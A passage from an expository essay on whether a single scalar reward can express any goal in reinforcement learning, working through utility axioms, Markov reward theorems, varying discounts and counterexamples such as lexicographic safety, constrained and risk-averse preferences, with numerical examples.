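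- **Transitivity.** A person who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate. Someone whose preferences ran in a circle might pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original snack and less money.
- **Independence.** Two coins have the same bias. One gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. A person who prefers apples to bananas must prefer the apple coin, whatever the bias, as long as heads is possible.
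- **Continuity.** If a person ranks the apple first, the banana second and the chocolate last, there are some odds at which a gamble between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana. This excludes outcomes so bad that a person would accept no risk of them at all.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining that the coin has already landed but is still covered. If it shows tails, the person gets chocolate whichever gamble they chose. If it shows heads, the choice is between an apple and a banana, so the person's preference between those two should determine which gamble they prefer.

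The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them, meaning that one gamble is preferred to another whenever its expected utility is higher. The proof constructs u from the break-even odds. If an apple has a utility of 1, chocolate has a utility of 0, and the person is indifferent between a banana and a gamble with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, then the banana has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of apple or chocolate has an expected utility of 0.5, so the person should prefer the banana. The values 1 and 0 are arbitrary, much like the choice of a temperature scale, but fixing them determines all the other utilities.

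Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised this theorem in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

### Rewards that depend on the whole history

The theorem also applies to histories, so each history has a utility, and the designer can set the reward at every step to the change in utility, as described earlier. The four axioms therefore guarantee a single reward, as long as it may depend on everything that has happened.

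This largely settles the 2011 dispute in principle. If the histories include all the signals that matter, and someone's preferences over those histories satisfy the four axioms, one number is enough. In Legg and Hutter's model, the limits on computability and total reward still apply.

A reward that depends on the whole history can be very complicated. With two possible observations and two actions, each step has four possible forms, so there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, histories of ten steps, and each might need its own utility. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, would need four numbers, along with any discounts. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on the whole history.

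### A cliff with three paths

The usual formula for combining Markov rewards applies the same discount factor at every step. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) found reasonable-looking preferences that this formula cannot reproduce. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb. Pitis assigns a utility of 100 to staying on the low path, 0 to staying on the middle path, and 50 to staying on the high path. He also assigns utilities to plans in which the agent eventually jumps down.

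For example, suppose an agent on the high path gets 70 if it heads down to the low path at once, and 60 if it waits one step first. If r is the reward for a step along the high path and γ is the discount, then 60 = r + 70γ. With γ = 0.9, r is −3, so staying on the high path forever is worth −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30. On the middle path, suppose jumping at once is worth 80 and waiting one step is worth 70. The same calculation gives −20 for staying on it forever.

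The reward ranks the middle path above the high path, although the middle path has a utility of 0 and the high path has a utility of 50. Changing γ doesn't help, because the high path always scores exactly 10 less than the middle one.

Letting the discount vary between steps solves the problem. If each step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, waiting one step is worth 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60, and staying forever is worth 50, since 25 + 0.5 × 50 = 50. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875 give the correct values of 70 and 0.

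Pitis proved that this kind of formula follows from the four axioms and three others. The most important of the three is dynamic consistency, which requires that if two plans begin with the same action, the agent's preference between them doesn't change once it has taken that action. The discount can exceed 1 at some steps, provided the distant future eventually stops mattering.

### Ignoring the past

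Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar formula by adding a single axiom, memorylessness, which requires that the past not affect how the agent compares possible futures. For example, a traveller who prefers one restaurant to another must prefer it whichever road she has taken. The smaller-total rule for food and water breaks this axiom because the better choice depends on what the animal already has.

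Under memorylessness, a step can still change how much the future matters. Suppose a mountain road is worth 3 but tires the traveller so much that everything afterwards counts for half. A motorway is worth 2 and has no lasting effect. One restaurant is worth 10 and another 8.

The mountain road followed by the better restaurant is worth 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. The motorway followed by the worse restaurant is worth 2 + 8 = 10. So the traveller prefers the mountain road on its own and the better restaurant on its own, but she prefers the motorway with the worse restaurant to the mountain road with the better one.

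A plain sum of rewards cannot produce this pattern. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proved that guaranteeing a plain sum requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Under additivity, the traveller can choose the best road and the best restaurant separately. They also describe an even stricter axiom for cases where only the final result counts. It suits chess and tennis, but not gymnastics or diving, where the whole performance matters.

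### Temporal γ-indifference

Bowling and colleagues brought these cases together in one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting a step t in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The factor can vary from step to step but must be the same for every pair of futures.

An axiom about preferences cannot mention utilities that the theorem has yet to derive. Bowling and colleagues therefore express the idea as indifference between two gambles:

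1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t, then A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × B

1/(1 + γ(t)) × (t, then B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) × A

Here A and B are the possible futures, and the fractions are probabilities. For the mountain road, γ(t) is 0.5, so the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. If A is the better restaurant and B the worse one, then after the mountain road A is worth 8 and B is worth 7.

- A 2/3 chance of the road and then A, with a 1/3 chance of B alone, is worth 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 8 = 8.
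- A 2/3 chance of the road and then B, with a 1/3 chance of A alone, is worth 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 10 = 8.

The gambles are equally good, as the axiom requires. The road has shrunk the gap between the restaurants from 2 to 1. A single pair is a weak test, because some value of γ(t) will fit unless the road widens the gap or reverses the order. A third option makes the test stricter. If a café is worth 4 on its own, the gap of 4 between it and the worse restaurant must also halve.

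The Markov Reward Theorem states that preferences satisfy the four axioms and temporal γ-indifference exactly when there are a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where t·h means step t followed by history h. The main part of the proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Then apply the axiom with A = h and B = the empty history. Taking expected utilities on both sides gives

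u(t·h)/(1 + γ(t)) = r(t)/(1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h)/(1 + γ(t))

and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives the formula.

The formula covers several standard kinds of reinforcement learning. A discount of 1 at every step gives a plain sum of rewards, a constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a discount of 0 can mark the end of a game, after which no reward counts.

| Conditions on the preferences | What reproduces them |
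|---|---|
| The four axioms | A reward that may depend on the whole history |
| The four axioms and memorylessness | A Markov reward and a positive multiplier for each step |
| The four axioms and temporal γ-indifference | A Markov reward and a discount from 0 to 1 for each step |
| The four axioms and additivity | A Markov reward, simply added up |

Bowling and colleagues published a Lean formalisation of their theorem, along with an algorithm that constructs the reward. The algorithm considers each possible step alone and each step taken twice in a row. It sorts these short histories by preference, then searches for the odds that make a gamble between the best and worst histories exactly as good as each one. Those odds yield utilities, as in the banana example.

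The reward for a step is then u(t), and its discount is u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. Driving the mountain road once is worth 3, and driving it twice is worth 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so the discount is 4.5/3 − 1 = 0.5. For a step worth 0, the formula divides by zero, so the step has to be compared using some other continuation. With 10 observations and 4 actions there are 40 possible steps, so the algorithm ranks only about 80 short histories, but it needs someone who can compare gambles precisely and consistently.

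### Who computes the reward

The theorem covers two cases, which Bowling and colleagues call subjective and objective goals. With subjective goals, the preferences concern the agent's own observations and actions, so the agent can compute the reward itself. With objective goals, the preferences belong to a designer, who may see things the agent does not, so the designer has to compute the reward and send it to the agent.

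The claim that extra reward signals can go into the sensory channels assumes that goals are subjective, meaning that they are preferences about the agent's own history. Preferences about the signals fit this description once all the signals are in the agent's observations. A kitchen robot that sees separate scores for cleanliness and safety can compute its own total if it knows how to combine them. If only the owner sees the safety score, one reward may still express the owner's goal, but the robot depends on the owner to send it.

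Legg and Hutter's measure can use either kind of goal, because in their model the reward always comes from the environment.

When the discount varies, the agent needs both a reward and a discount at every step, which is two numbers instead of one. Bowling and colleagues avoid this by having the designer apply the discount before sending the reward. The reward for the better restaurant is then 5 after the mountain road and 10 after the motorway, and the agent only has to add up what it receives, as in Legg and Hutter's formula for V. But the designer has to remember which road the traveller took, so the number sent no longer depends only on the latest step.

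The designer can also add a record of the past, such as running totals, to the states on which the reward depends. This handles many goals that violate temporal γ-indifference.

### Agents that value their own choices

Some common training methods give an agent a bonus for choosing randomly. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the agent's policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over the available actions. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that this bonus violates independence.

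Suppose two actions each lead to an outcome worth 10. By the independence axiom, a fair coin toss between them is also worth 10. But an agent that receives an entropy bonus of standard size and chooses each action with equal probability values its situation at about 10.69. No reward based on the history can supply the extra 0.69, because the history records which action the agent took but not the probability of each action.

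Pitis keeps the four axioms by applying them only to plans in which the agent doesn't randomise. Independence then covers randomness in the environment, which he calls chance, but not the agent's own randomness, which he calls choice. He adds separate axioms for choice. The relative odds of two actions must depend only on the difference in their values, not on what else is available. The probability of choosing an action must depend only on how much value the agent would lose if that action disappeared. Better actions must be more likely, and improving an option must never make the agent worse off.

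These axioms determine the agent's policy and the value of its choices, apart from one number, β, that sets how strongly it favours better actions:

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ)

The sum runs over the available actions, and Q is the value of each. With β = 1 and actions worth 10 and 9, the agent chooses the better action 73% of the time, so the average value is 9.73. The bonus raises it to 10.31. Without the bonus, adding the action worth 9 would lower the agent's value from 10 to 9.73. Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose.

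The result is coherent, but it keeps the axioms by narrowing what they apply to. If the forest and the river are equally valuable to such an agent, it strictly prefers randomising between them to being sent to either one, a preference no ordinary reward can express. Pitis also acknowledges that his axiom about losing an action is strong and that much of the result depends on it. The rule about relative odds has strange effects when options are near-duplicates. Given eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of one another, the agent picks from those ten 91% of the time.

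### Whether intelligent agents must satisfy the axioms

The theorem by Bowling and colleagues identifies the conditions under which the reward hypothesis holds. They say it neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. Even a proof checked in Lean does not show that anyone's goals meet those conditions.

The best arguments for the axioms describe what goes wrong without them. Circular preferences can cost an agent money, as in the snack example. Bowling and colleagues defend independence with a weaker principle, which they consider much harder to reject. Under this principle, what serves a goal after some event should not depend on events that could have happened but did not. They compare violations of the principle to a familiar inconsistency in people, who may prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but take the $100 when the hundredth day comes.

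Independence is strictly stronger than this principle, so someone could accept the principle and still reject independence, the axiom that the theorem needs. Arguments about losing money show that such preferences can be costly, but they don't show that an agent with them cannot be intelligent.

Human behaviour is also hard to fit to these axioms. Li calls completeness an idealisation, since people sometimes find options hard to compare, and notes that experiments have found violations of independence. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This is a good answer when people make mistakes, but not when the goal itself is incomplete, as it may be for someone with no settled view on how justice compares with mercy.

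*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops the continuity axiom, keeps the other three and adds a form of memorylessness. These assumptions still yield rewards, but as a list in strict order of priority. David Abel, one of Bowling's co-authors, later criticised the reward hypothesis with two colleagues in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which counts it among three dogmas that have shaped the field.

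### Reward as a notation

In September 2026 Abel and Ho proposed treating reward as a notation for goals. They borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of a sentence, and semantics, its meaning. A reward of 7 has no meaning until a rule combines rewards into a value for each policy, and those values express preferences between policies. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing, just as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

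On this account, halving every reward in an environment doesn't change the preferences, so the goal is the same. But it also halves V, and with it the environment's contribution to Υ. Oddly, then, an agent's universal intelligence score depends partly on the scale used to express the goal as rewards.

Abel and Ho's account also helps to explain why a reward that captures a goal may still be hard to use. Eating out less and cooking at home more are similar goals, but starting to plan a dish is easier than listing all the restaurants to avoid. In reinforcement learning, Markov rewards are popular largely because efficient algorithms can work with them, which is separate from how many goals they can express.

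Changing a reward function to make learning easier can accidentally change the goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, also aims to beat the previous day's time. If only improvement earns a reward, the best policy is to repeatedly get slower and then faster. An equal penalty for getting slower removes this incentive because the rewards and penalties in each cycle cancel.

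### Finding the reward

Designers rarely start with a complete set of preferences. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a method that assumes the reward is a weighted sum of terms. Designers choose the terms, then find the weights by asking people to compare examples. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the method ends with a range of weights that fit all the answers.

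That assumption can fail even when the preferences satisfy all four axioms. If the terms are total food and total water, and the owner prefers the meadow to both the forest and the river, no weights on those terms fit the owner's answers. The designer has to realise that the list needs another term, such as the smaller of the two totals.

A proof that a reward exists may give little help in finding one. Pitis (2019) proved that for any preferences satisfying his axioms, there is a reward with a fixed discount under which the most preferred policy is optimal. But his formula for that reward uses the utility of behaving optimally after each action, so writing it down requires already knowing much of the solution.

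It also guarantees nothing about how the reward ranks the other policies. In the cliff example, the reward correctly ranks the low path highest, but an agent choosing between only the other two would stay on the middle path, worth 0, rather than take the high path, worth 50.

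## Counterexamples: goals that a single reward number cannot express

In their 2026 list of ways to write down goals, Abel and Ho judge that Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, cannot express constrained, lexicographic or risk-sensitive goals. A single reward can express some of these goals if it can depend on more of the history. Others violate one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so no single reward can reproduce all the preferences, however much history it uses.

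### Two rooms in different colours

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a goal as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the goal if every acceptable policy is optimal and every other policy is worse. They prove that some goals have no such Markov reward. In their best-known counterexample, which has two states and two actions, the agent must take a different action in each state.

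Imagine a robot that walks back and forth between two rooms forever and repaints each one red or blue on every visit. Its owner wants the rooms to have different colours but doesn't mind which is which. A Markov reward can only attach a number to each colour in each room. The two acceptable policies are then worth

(left red + right blue) and (left blue + right red)

where each term is the discounted total from painting that room that colour. The two unacceptable policies are worth (left red + right red) and (left blue + right blue). Each pair adds up to the same four terms, so both pairs have the same average. At least one unacceptable policy must therefore do as well as one of the acceptable ones.

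The goal can be expressed by giving the robot a reward of 1 whenever it uses a different colour from the one it used in the previous room. The robot must then remember the previous colour or see it in its observation. Bowling and colleagues attribute the original failure to a violation of their temporal γ-indifference axiom, because blue is better than red after a red room but worse after a blue one. The goal is still reasonable, as the axiom is only a condition for leaving the past out of the reward. The problem does not arise in Legg and Hutter's model, where rewards may depend on the whole history.

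Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on how strictly the goal is read. If the owner wants at least one red room, three of the four policies are acceptable. No Markov reward makes all three equally good without making the fourth, which paints both rooms blue, just as good. But if the three only have to score higher than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each room painted red is enough.

Abel and colleagues also measured how often the problem arises by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express some of the sets but not all, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward, or reports that none exists, in polynomial time. They also proved that a goal can have a suitable reward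 in each of several environments without having a single reward that works in all of them. This would be a problem for a designer who doesn't know where a robot will work, but it doesn't affect Legg and Hutter's definition, which attaches a separate reward to each environment.

### A second reward instead of a memory

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) handles the same example with a vector reward. In the painting-robot version, blue paint earns (0, 0) and red paint earns (1, −1). With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy is acceptable if its expected discounted total is at least 2 in the first component and at least −8 in the second.

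| Policy, starting in the left room | First total | Second total | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blue | 0 | 0 | No |
| Left red, right blue | 5.3 | −5.3 | Yes |
| Left blue, right red | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
| Both red | 10 | −10 | No |

Miura proves that rewards and thresholds of this kind can separate any set of acceptable deterministic policies from any set of unacceptable ones, as long as no acceptable policy behaves identically to an unacceptable one in practice. This never requires more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

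The second number here is always minus the first, so it adds no information, and the example is weaker evidence for keeping several rewards than it looks. The counterexample depends on the thresholds, which require some red paint but not too much.

They also allow a policy that the owner would reject. A robot that tosses a fair coin on every visit has expected totals of 5 and −5, which meet both thresholds, although it paints the rooms the same colour half the time. No other choice of thresholds and rewards without memory would exclude this policy. On average, the coin-tosser uses each colour in each room exactly as often as an even mixture of the two acceptable policies, and Miura's conditions show that thresholds on expected totals can't exclude such a mixture. A single reward with memory, the one for switching colours, does exclude the coin-tosser, because it earns only half as much as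 a robot that always switches.

### States the agent never reaches

Abel and colleagues' other type of counterexample concerns what an agent would do in a state it never reaches. The only acceptable policy keeps the agent in the left state forever, but also specifies a particular action for the right state. No reward can make this policy better than one that differs only in the right state, because the agent never gets there.

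Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption, since they compare policies only by the histories they produce, and these two policies produce the same histories. That rule is sensible for judging results, though an owner might still care what a robot would do in a fire that never happens. An owner who thinks a fire is possible can give it some probability, and then the robot's behaviour in a fire affects its expected reward. Universal intelligence is similar, since an action that never matters in one environment will matter in others.

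*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that Markov rewards typically can't express what it calls modal tasks, in which success depends on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. One example is the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state".

A designer who knows the building can mark the places that have no way back and penalise the robot for entering them, but those marks would be wrong in a building with different doors. The robot's history does not always show whether it can go back either, since the robot may never have tried the door behind it. An extra signal helps if it reports whether the way back is open. Without that signal, the owner or the environment has to compute the reward and send it to the robot.

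### Objectives with different discount rates

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that procrastinates when choosing each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5, with a daily discount factor of 0.5, so playing today counts twice as much as playing tomorrow. A day of work earns 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of the discounted totals for work and play.

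| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But if the agent repeats the calculation every day, it gets the same answer each time and plays forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proved that no choice of weights solves this in general. He requires the individual objectives and the combined preferences to satisfy the four axioms and dynamic consistency, which rules out changing one's mind as the plan unfolds. He also requires the combined preferences to be indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective. These conditions force the combined value to be a weighted sum. But if the value of play shrinks by half each day and the value of work by a tenth, no single discount for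 the combined value can match both. The problem disappears if all the objectives have the same discount.

The agent can avoid this problem by keeping the weights from the first day. Under those weights, play on the second day counts five ninths (0.5/0.9) as much, relative to work, as play on the first. On the second day, another day of play is therefore worth about 0.28, less than the 0.3 lost by putting off work, so the agent starts working. Pitis's version of this fix requires remembering one extra number for each objective. In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment can apply both discounts before it sends the reward, so the agent needs no discount of its own.

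Whether the repaired goal is the right one depends on whose objectives it combines. It suits one person who makes a plan and wants to keep to it. But if Alice and her impatient husband Bob share a household robot, the repair gives Bob's wishes less weight every day, until the robot practically ignores him. Bob will be just as impatient next week and may want that day's pleasures to count in full. If the robot resets the weights to please him, it goes back to making plans it won't carry out. Pitis discusses compromises that give up some consistency in return for fairness between generations. More observations don't settle the matter, because someone has to decide whose present preferences count.

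### Safety before everything else

The remaining counterexamples violate one of the four axioms, so a longer memory is not enough. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, can still be represented by a list of utilities. The lists are compared in lexicographic order, so a later number counts only if all the earlier ones tie exactly.

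The 2025 paper *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, by Mehran Shakerinava, Siamak Ravanbakhsh and Adam Oberman, identifies a simple condition that leads to such a list. Under their Safety First axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every gamble without it. Suppose a robot's owner likes coffee slightly more than tea, and the terrible outcome is a death. Continuity requires some odds at which a gamble between coffee and a death is exactly as good as tea. Under Safety First no such odds exist, because any chance of a death makes the gamble worse than tea, and without that chance the gamble is just coffee, which is better than tea.

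In this setting, two numbers are enough. The first is minus the probability of disaster, and the second is the expected reward, counting runs that end in disaster as zero. Coffee worth 5 followed by a 10% chance of disaster has a utility of (−0.1, 4.5). The agent compares options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties.

A single reward with a large penalty for death cannot reproduce Safety First, because with any finite penalty the agent will still accept a small enough risk. If a death subtracts 1,000 from the reward, an agent offered a gain of 1 at a risk p of death has an expected reward of 1 − 1,000p, so it accepts any risk below 0.001. With a penalty of a million, it accepts any risk below one in a million.

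But probably no one should want Safety First. An agent that followed it would give up any benefit, such as curing a disease, to reduce the chance of disaster by one part in a trillion trillion. Almost any two actions carry slightly different risks, so the agent would nearly always decide by the first number alone. The problem is worse for an agent like AIXI, which gives some probability to every computable environment that fits its history, including one in which the kettle explodes. The paper acknowledges that objectives that can't be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough in a known and fixed environment. In most cases, then, continuity looks more reasonable than the goal that violates it. Extra observations may help the agent estimate the risk, but they don't change how it weighs the risk against everything else.

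### When a large penalty is enough

Safety can still come first with a single reward if the agent has only finitely many options and cannot mix them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VSPO*, prove this as part of an analysis of language-model training. Each option i has a main reward x(i) and a second score y(i). Let the target i* be the option with the highest x among those with the highest y. If the target is unique, it is also the only option that maximises x + αy, provided that α exceeds

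[x(i) − x(i*)] / [y(i*) − y(i)]

for every option i with a lower y than the target, and isn't negative.

Suppose y is the probability of safety:

| Option | Reward x | Safety y | x + 8,000y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 8,002 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 8,003 |
| C | 10 | 0.999 | 8,002 |

Suppose the designer wants the agent to choose B, which has a safety of 1 and a reward of 3, over an option with a safety of 0.999 and a reward of 10. A single number can express this preference if it adds the reward to the safety multiplied by a large enough weight. The weight must exceed (10 − 3)/(1 − 0.999) = 7,000, so 8,000 is enough. But the designer needs to know the options beforehand, because a new one with a safety of 0.9999 and a reward of 10 would raise the required weight to 70,000.

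The weighted sum finds the best option but doesn't reproduce the whole lexicographic order once the agent can randomise. Suppose the agent chooses B 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. This mixture carries a small risk, so Safety First ranks it below A, but the weighted sum gives it 8,002.99, more than A's 8,002. A larger weight doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can always choose C so rarely that the mixture still scores higher than A.

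This matters more for a measure of intelligence than for an engineer who wants one good policy. The engineer may only need B to rank first, but a measure also has to rank all the imperfect agents.

### The Archimedean trap

Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that real-numbered rewards will probably not lead to general intelligence. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, which means that adding any positive amount repeatedly will eventually pass any given number. Alexander imagines an endless series of songs, each significantly more beautiful than the last, and another song significantly more beautiful than all of them. If "significantly" means at least one point and the best song gets a million points, the scores in the series pass that total after about a million songs.

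For readers who doubt that beauty works like this, he offers a series of mathematical theories, each of which proves the previous one consistent, and another theory stronger than all of them. He argues that an intelligent agent should at least be able to attempt to write strong theories, but that no real-numbered reward describes this task accurately.

The proof depends on the fixed minimum gap. If the songs get 0, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and the best song gets 1, the scores rank every song correctly. Alexander acknowledges that shrinking gaps can preserve the order, but objects that the later songs then have almost the same score. The same method works for any ranking of a computer's possible outputs. There are only countably many, so one can list them and give each in turn a score between those of its nearest neighbours in the ranking that already have scores. An agent that chooses among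 outcomes that are certain, and can tell the scores apart, will then choose correctly.

The size of the gaps matters when the agent faces gambles. Someone may insist that every step up the series is worth as much as the one before, and that no number of steps adds up to the best song. For this person, even a tiny chance of the best song outweighs any number of steps, which violates continuity. So the trap is a real limit, but it is the same one as in lexicographic goals, and it depends on a strong claim about value that doesn't follow from the order of the songs or theories.

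Alexander also anticipates the reply that a large finite reward can stand in for an infinite one. In his example, a red button always gives a reward of 1. A blue button gives an infinite reward on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and nothing on the other presses. If the designer replaces the infinite reward with a million, the agent eventually has to press the blue button more than a million times to get the next reward, and the red button becomes the better choice. Making the blue button's rewards grow would prevent this, but Alexander objects that the designer would then be building the right actions into the reward, which wouldn't be feasible in a complicated environment.

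There is a rule that doesn't mention the buttons at all. After n jackpots and m ordinary payments, let the total reward so far be

1 − 2^(−n) + 2^(−(n+1)) × (1 − 2^(−m))

With no jackpots, the total stays below 1/2; with one, it lies between 1/2 and 3/4, and so on. One more jackpot therefore always outweighs any number of ordinary payments, and the total never exceeds Legg and Hutter's cap of 1. The reward at each step is the increase in this total, so the agent or the environment has to count both jackpots and ordinary payments.

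This rule fails only when outcomes are uncertain. After ten jackpots and no ordinary payments, the next jackpot adds 2^(−11) and an ordinary payment adds 2^(−12). The agent would prefer a sure ordinary payment to a 40% chance of a jackpot, while someone who thought jackpots infinitely better would choose the 40% chance.

Alexander would replace real numbers with a richer system, such as the surreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities, but he hesitates to call them practical. He also suggests training agents on comparisons instead of numerical rewards. He extends his argument to Legg and Hutter's measure, claiming that real-numbered scores must be misleading if there is an endless series of agents, each significantly more intelligent than the last. Scores on their measure lie between 0 and 1, so they must bunch together in such a series, but a small difference in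 score can still put two agents in the right order.

### Limits on an average

Constrained goals ask an agent to maximise one expected reward while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues use an example in which the agent goes left or right twice, which gives four possible histories. It has to maximise its first expected reward without letting its second expected reward fall below zero, and any policy that respects the limit beats any policy that doesn't. These made-up payoffs show the problem:

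| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 10 | −2 |
| Left, right | 3 | 1 |
| Right, left | 4 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 4 |

A coin toss between the last two histories averages (2, 2), which is within the limit. It is better than going left twice, which gives (10, −2) and is outside the limit.

Now a second coin is tossed before the agent acts. On heads the agent goes right twice regardless of its plan, and on tails it follows its plan. A plan to go left twice averages (5, 1), and a plan to toss the first coin averages (1, 3). Both respect the limit, so going left twice is better. This breaks independence, because the agent does the same thing on heads under either plan, so that case should not affect which plan is better.

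The best policy is to go left twice with probability 2/3 and right twice with probability 1/3, which averages about (6.7, 0). No single reward makes this mixture the only optimal policy, just as none makes the animal strictly prefer a coin flip to both the forest and the river.

As with other rules that score averages, the designer can often score actual results instead, such as the whole year's total for a yearly budget or each patient's result for medical safety. A utility function can then give a low score to each history that breaks the limit. Observing the second reward helps the agent keep track of the actual total, but it doesn't help if the designer insists on limiting the average over possible outcomes.

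Hamidi and Deacon argue that animals have constrained goals, because hunger, temperature and other bodily variables have lethal limits. An animal might gather food while keeping its risk of death under a fixed cap, and its best policy might be to forage with probability one half. They concede that having many drives doesn't by itself rule out a single reward number, so their argument depends on the cap. But lethal limits don't require a cap on risk. An animal could instead treat every increase in its risk of death as bad and weigh it against food, which satisfies independence. An animal with a strict cap would behave oddly by comparison, since it would ignore a large risk just under the cap but refuse a tiny increase that took it over.

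Some rules rank policies by several expected totals. Skalse and Abate prove, more generally, that a Markov reward can reproduce such a rule only if the rule is a weighted sum of the totals, provided the agent's states and discount stay the same. This excludes constrained and lexicographic goals, rules based only on the lowest total, and rules based on how many totals reach a threshold. The exceptions are trivial, such as when one total is always the lowest.

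The theorem requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. Making one policy optimal is much easier, since the designer can reward the prescribed action in each state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that engineers can rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to compare imperfect policies correctly. Their result doesn't cover rewards that depend on more of the past. Such rewards can express the rules that score actual totals, but not the ones that score averages.

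### Aversion to risk

Many people would prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. This preference doesn't break any of the four axioms. If the utility of a total is its square root, the sure 5 has a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 1.66.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can't express preferences given by a utility function of another reward's total, unless the utility is just the total multiplied by a number and shifted. The reason is again memory: the value of an extra reward depends on how much the agent has already collected. If the utility is the square root of the total, an extra reward of 1 adds 1 when the agent has nothing, but only about 0.16 when it already has 9. Including a running total in the agent's state solves this, so ordinary risk aversion is a counterexample to Markov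 rewards but not to a single reward.

Bowling and colleagues give an example of a goal that penalizes variance, which measures how widely results spread around their average. An agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. The second policy scores higher when the penalty is more than 2 for each unit of variance. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent can follow this policy if it remembers the first reward.

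However, the policy is strange, because after a lucky first reward the agent turns down another 1 that it could take without giving anything up, only to make its results more uniform. A designer can use memory to write a reward for this behaviour, but that reward has to be lower for a total of 2 than for a total of 1.

A variance penalty generally violates the independence axiom. With a penalty of 1 per unit of variance, a fair coin toss between 0 and 10 scores 5 − 25 = −20, while a sure 0 scores 0. The agent therefore prefers the sure 0 to a gamble that can only match or beat it, which is a fault in the goal rather than in the axiom.

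The economist Maurice Allais found a violation of independence that is easier to sympathize with, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) cites it against the axiom. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

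One explanation is that ending up with nothing feels worse after turning down a sure million. If so, the person cares about more than the money. If the observations in the history include the options on offer, a utility function can score getting nothing lower when a sure million was on offer than when both options were long shots, which removes the conflict. This fix doesn't work for someone who feels no such regret and values certainty for its own sake.

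### Values that nobody can compare

The completeness axiom requires a preference or indifference between any two outcomes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects that some things may not be comparable at all, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. It borrows the philosopher Ruth Chang's example that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. Robert Aumann had already criticised the axiom in 1962 for demanding too much of the person who has the preferences.

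A small improvement shows how this differs from indifference. Suppose a town council can pay for either a fairer court or a new park, and has no preference between them. If it were indifferent, adding one bench to the park would make the park the better choice. But the council may well still have no preference after the bench is added. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give the court and the original park the same number, and the park with the bench a higher one.

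A single reward can still match every preference the council has, including that a park with a bench is better than a park without one. But it also has to rank the court against both parks, so the designer makes a choice that the council never made. This may be harmless if somebody has to build one or the other anyway, but less so if an agent maximising the reward goes ahead with the park when the council would have wanted it to ask first.

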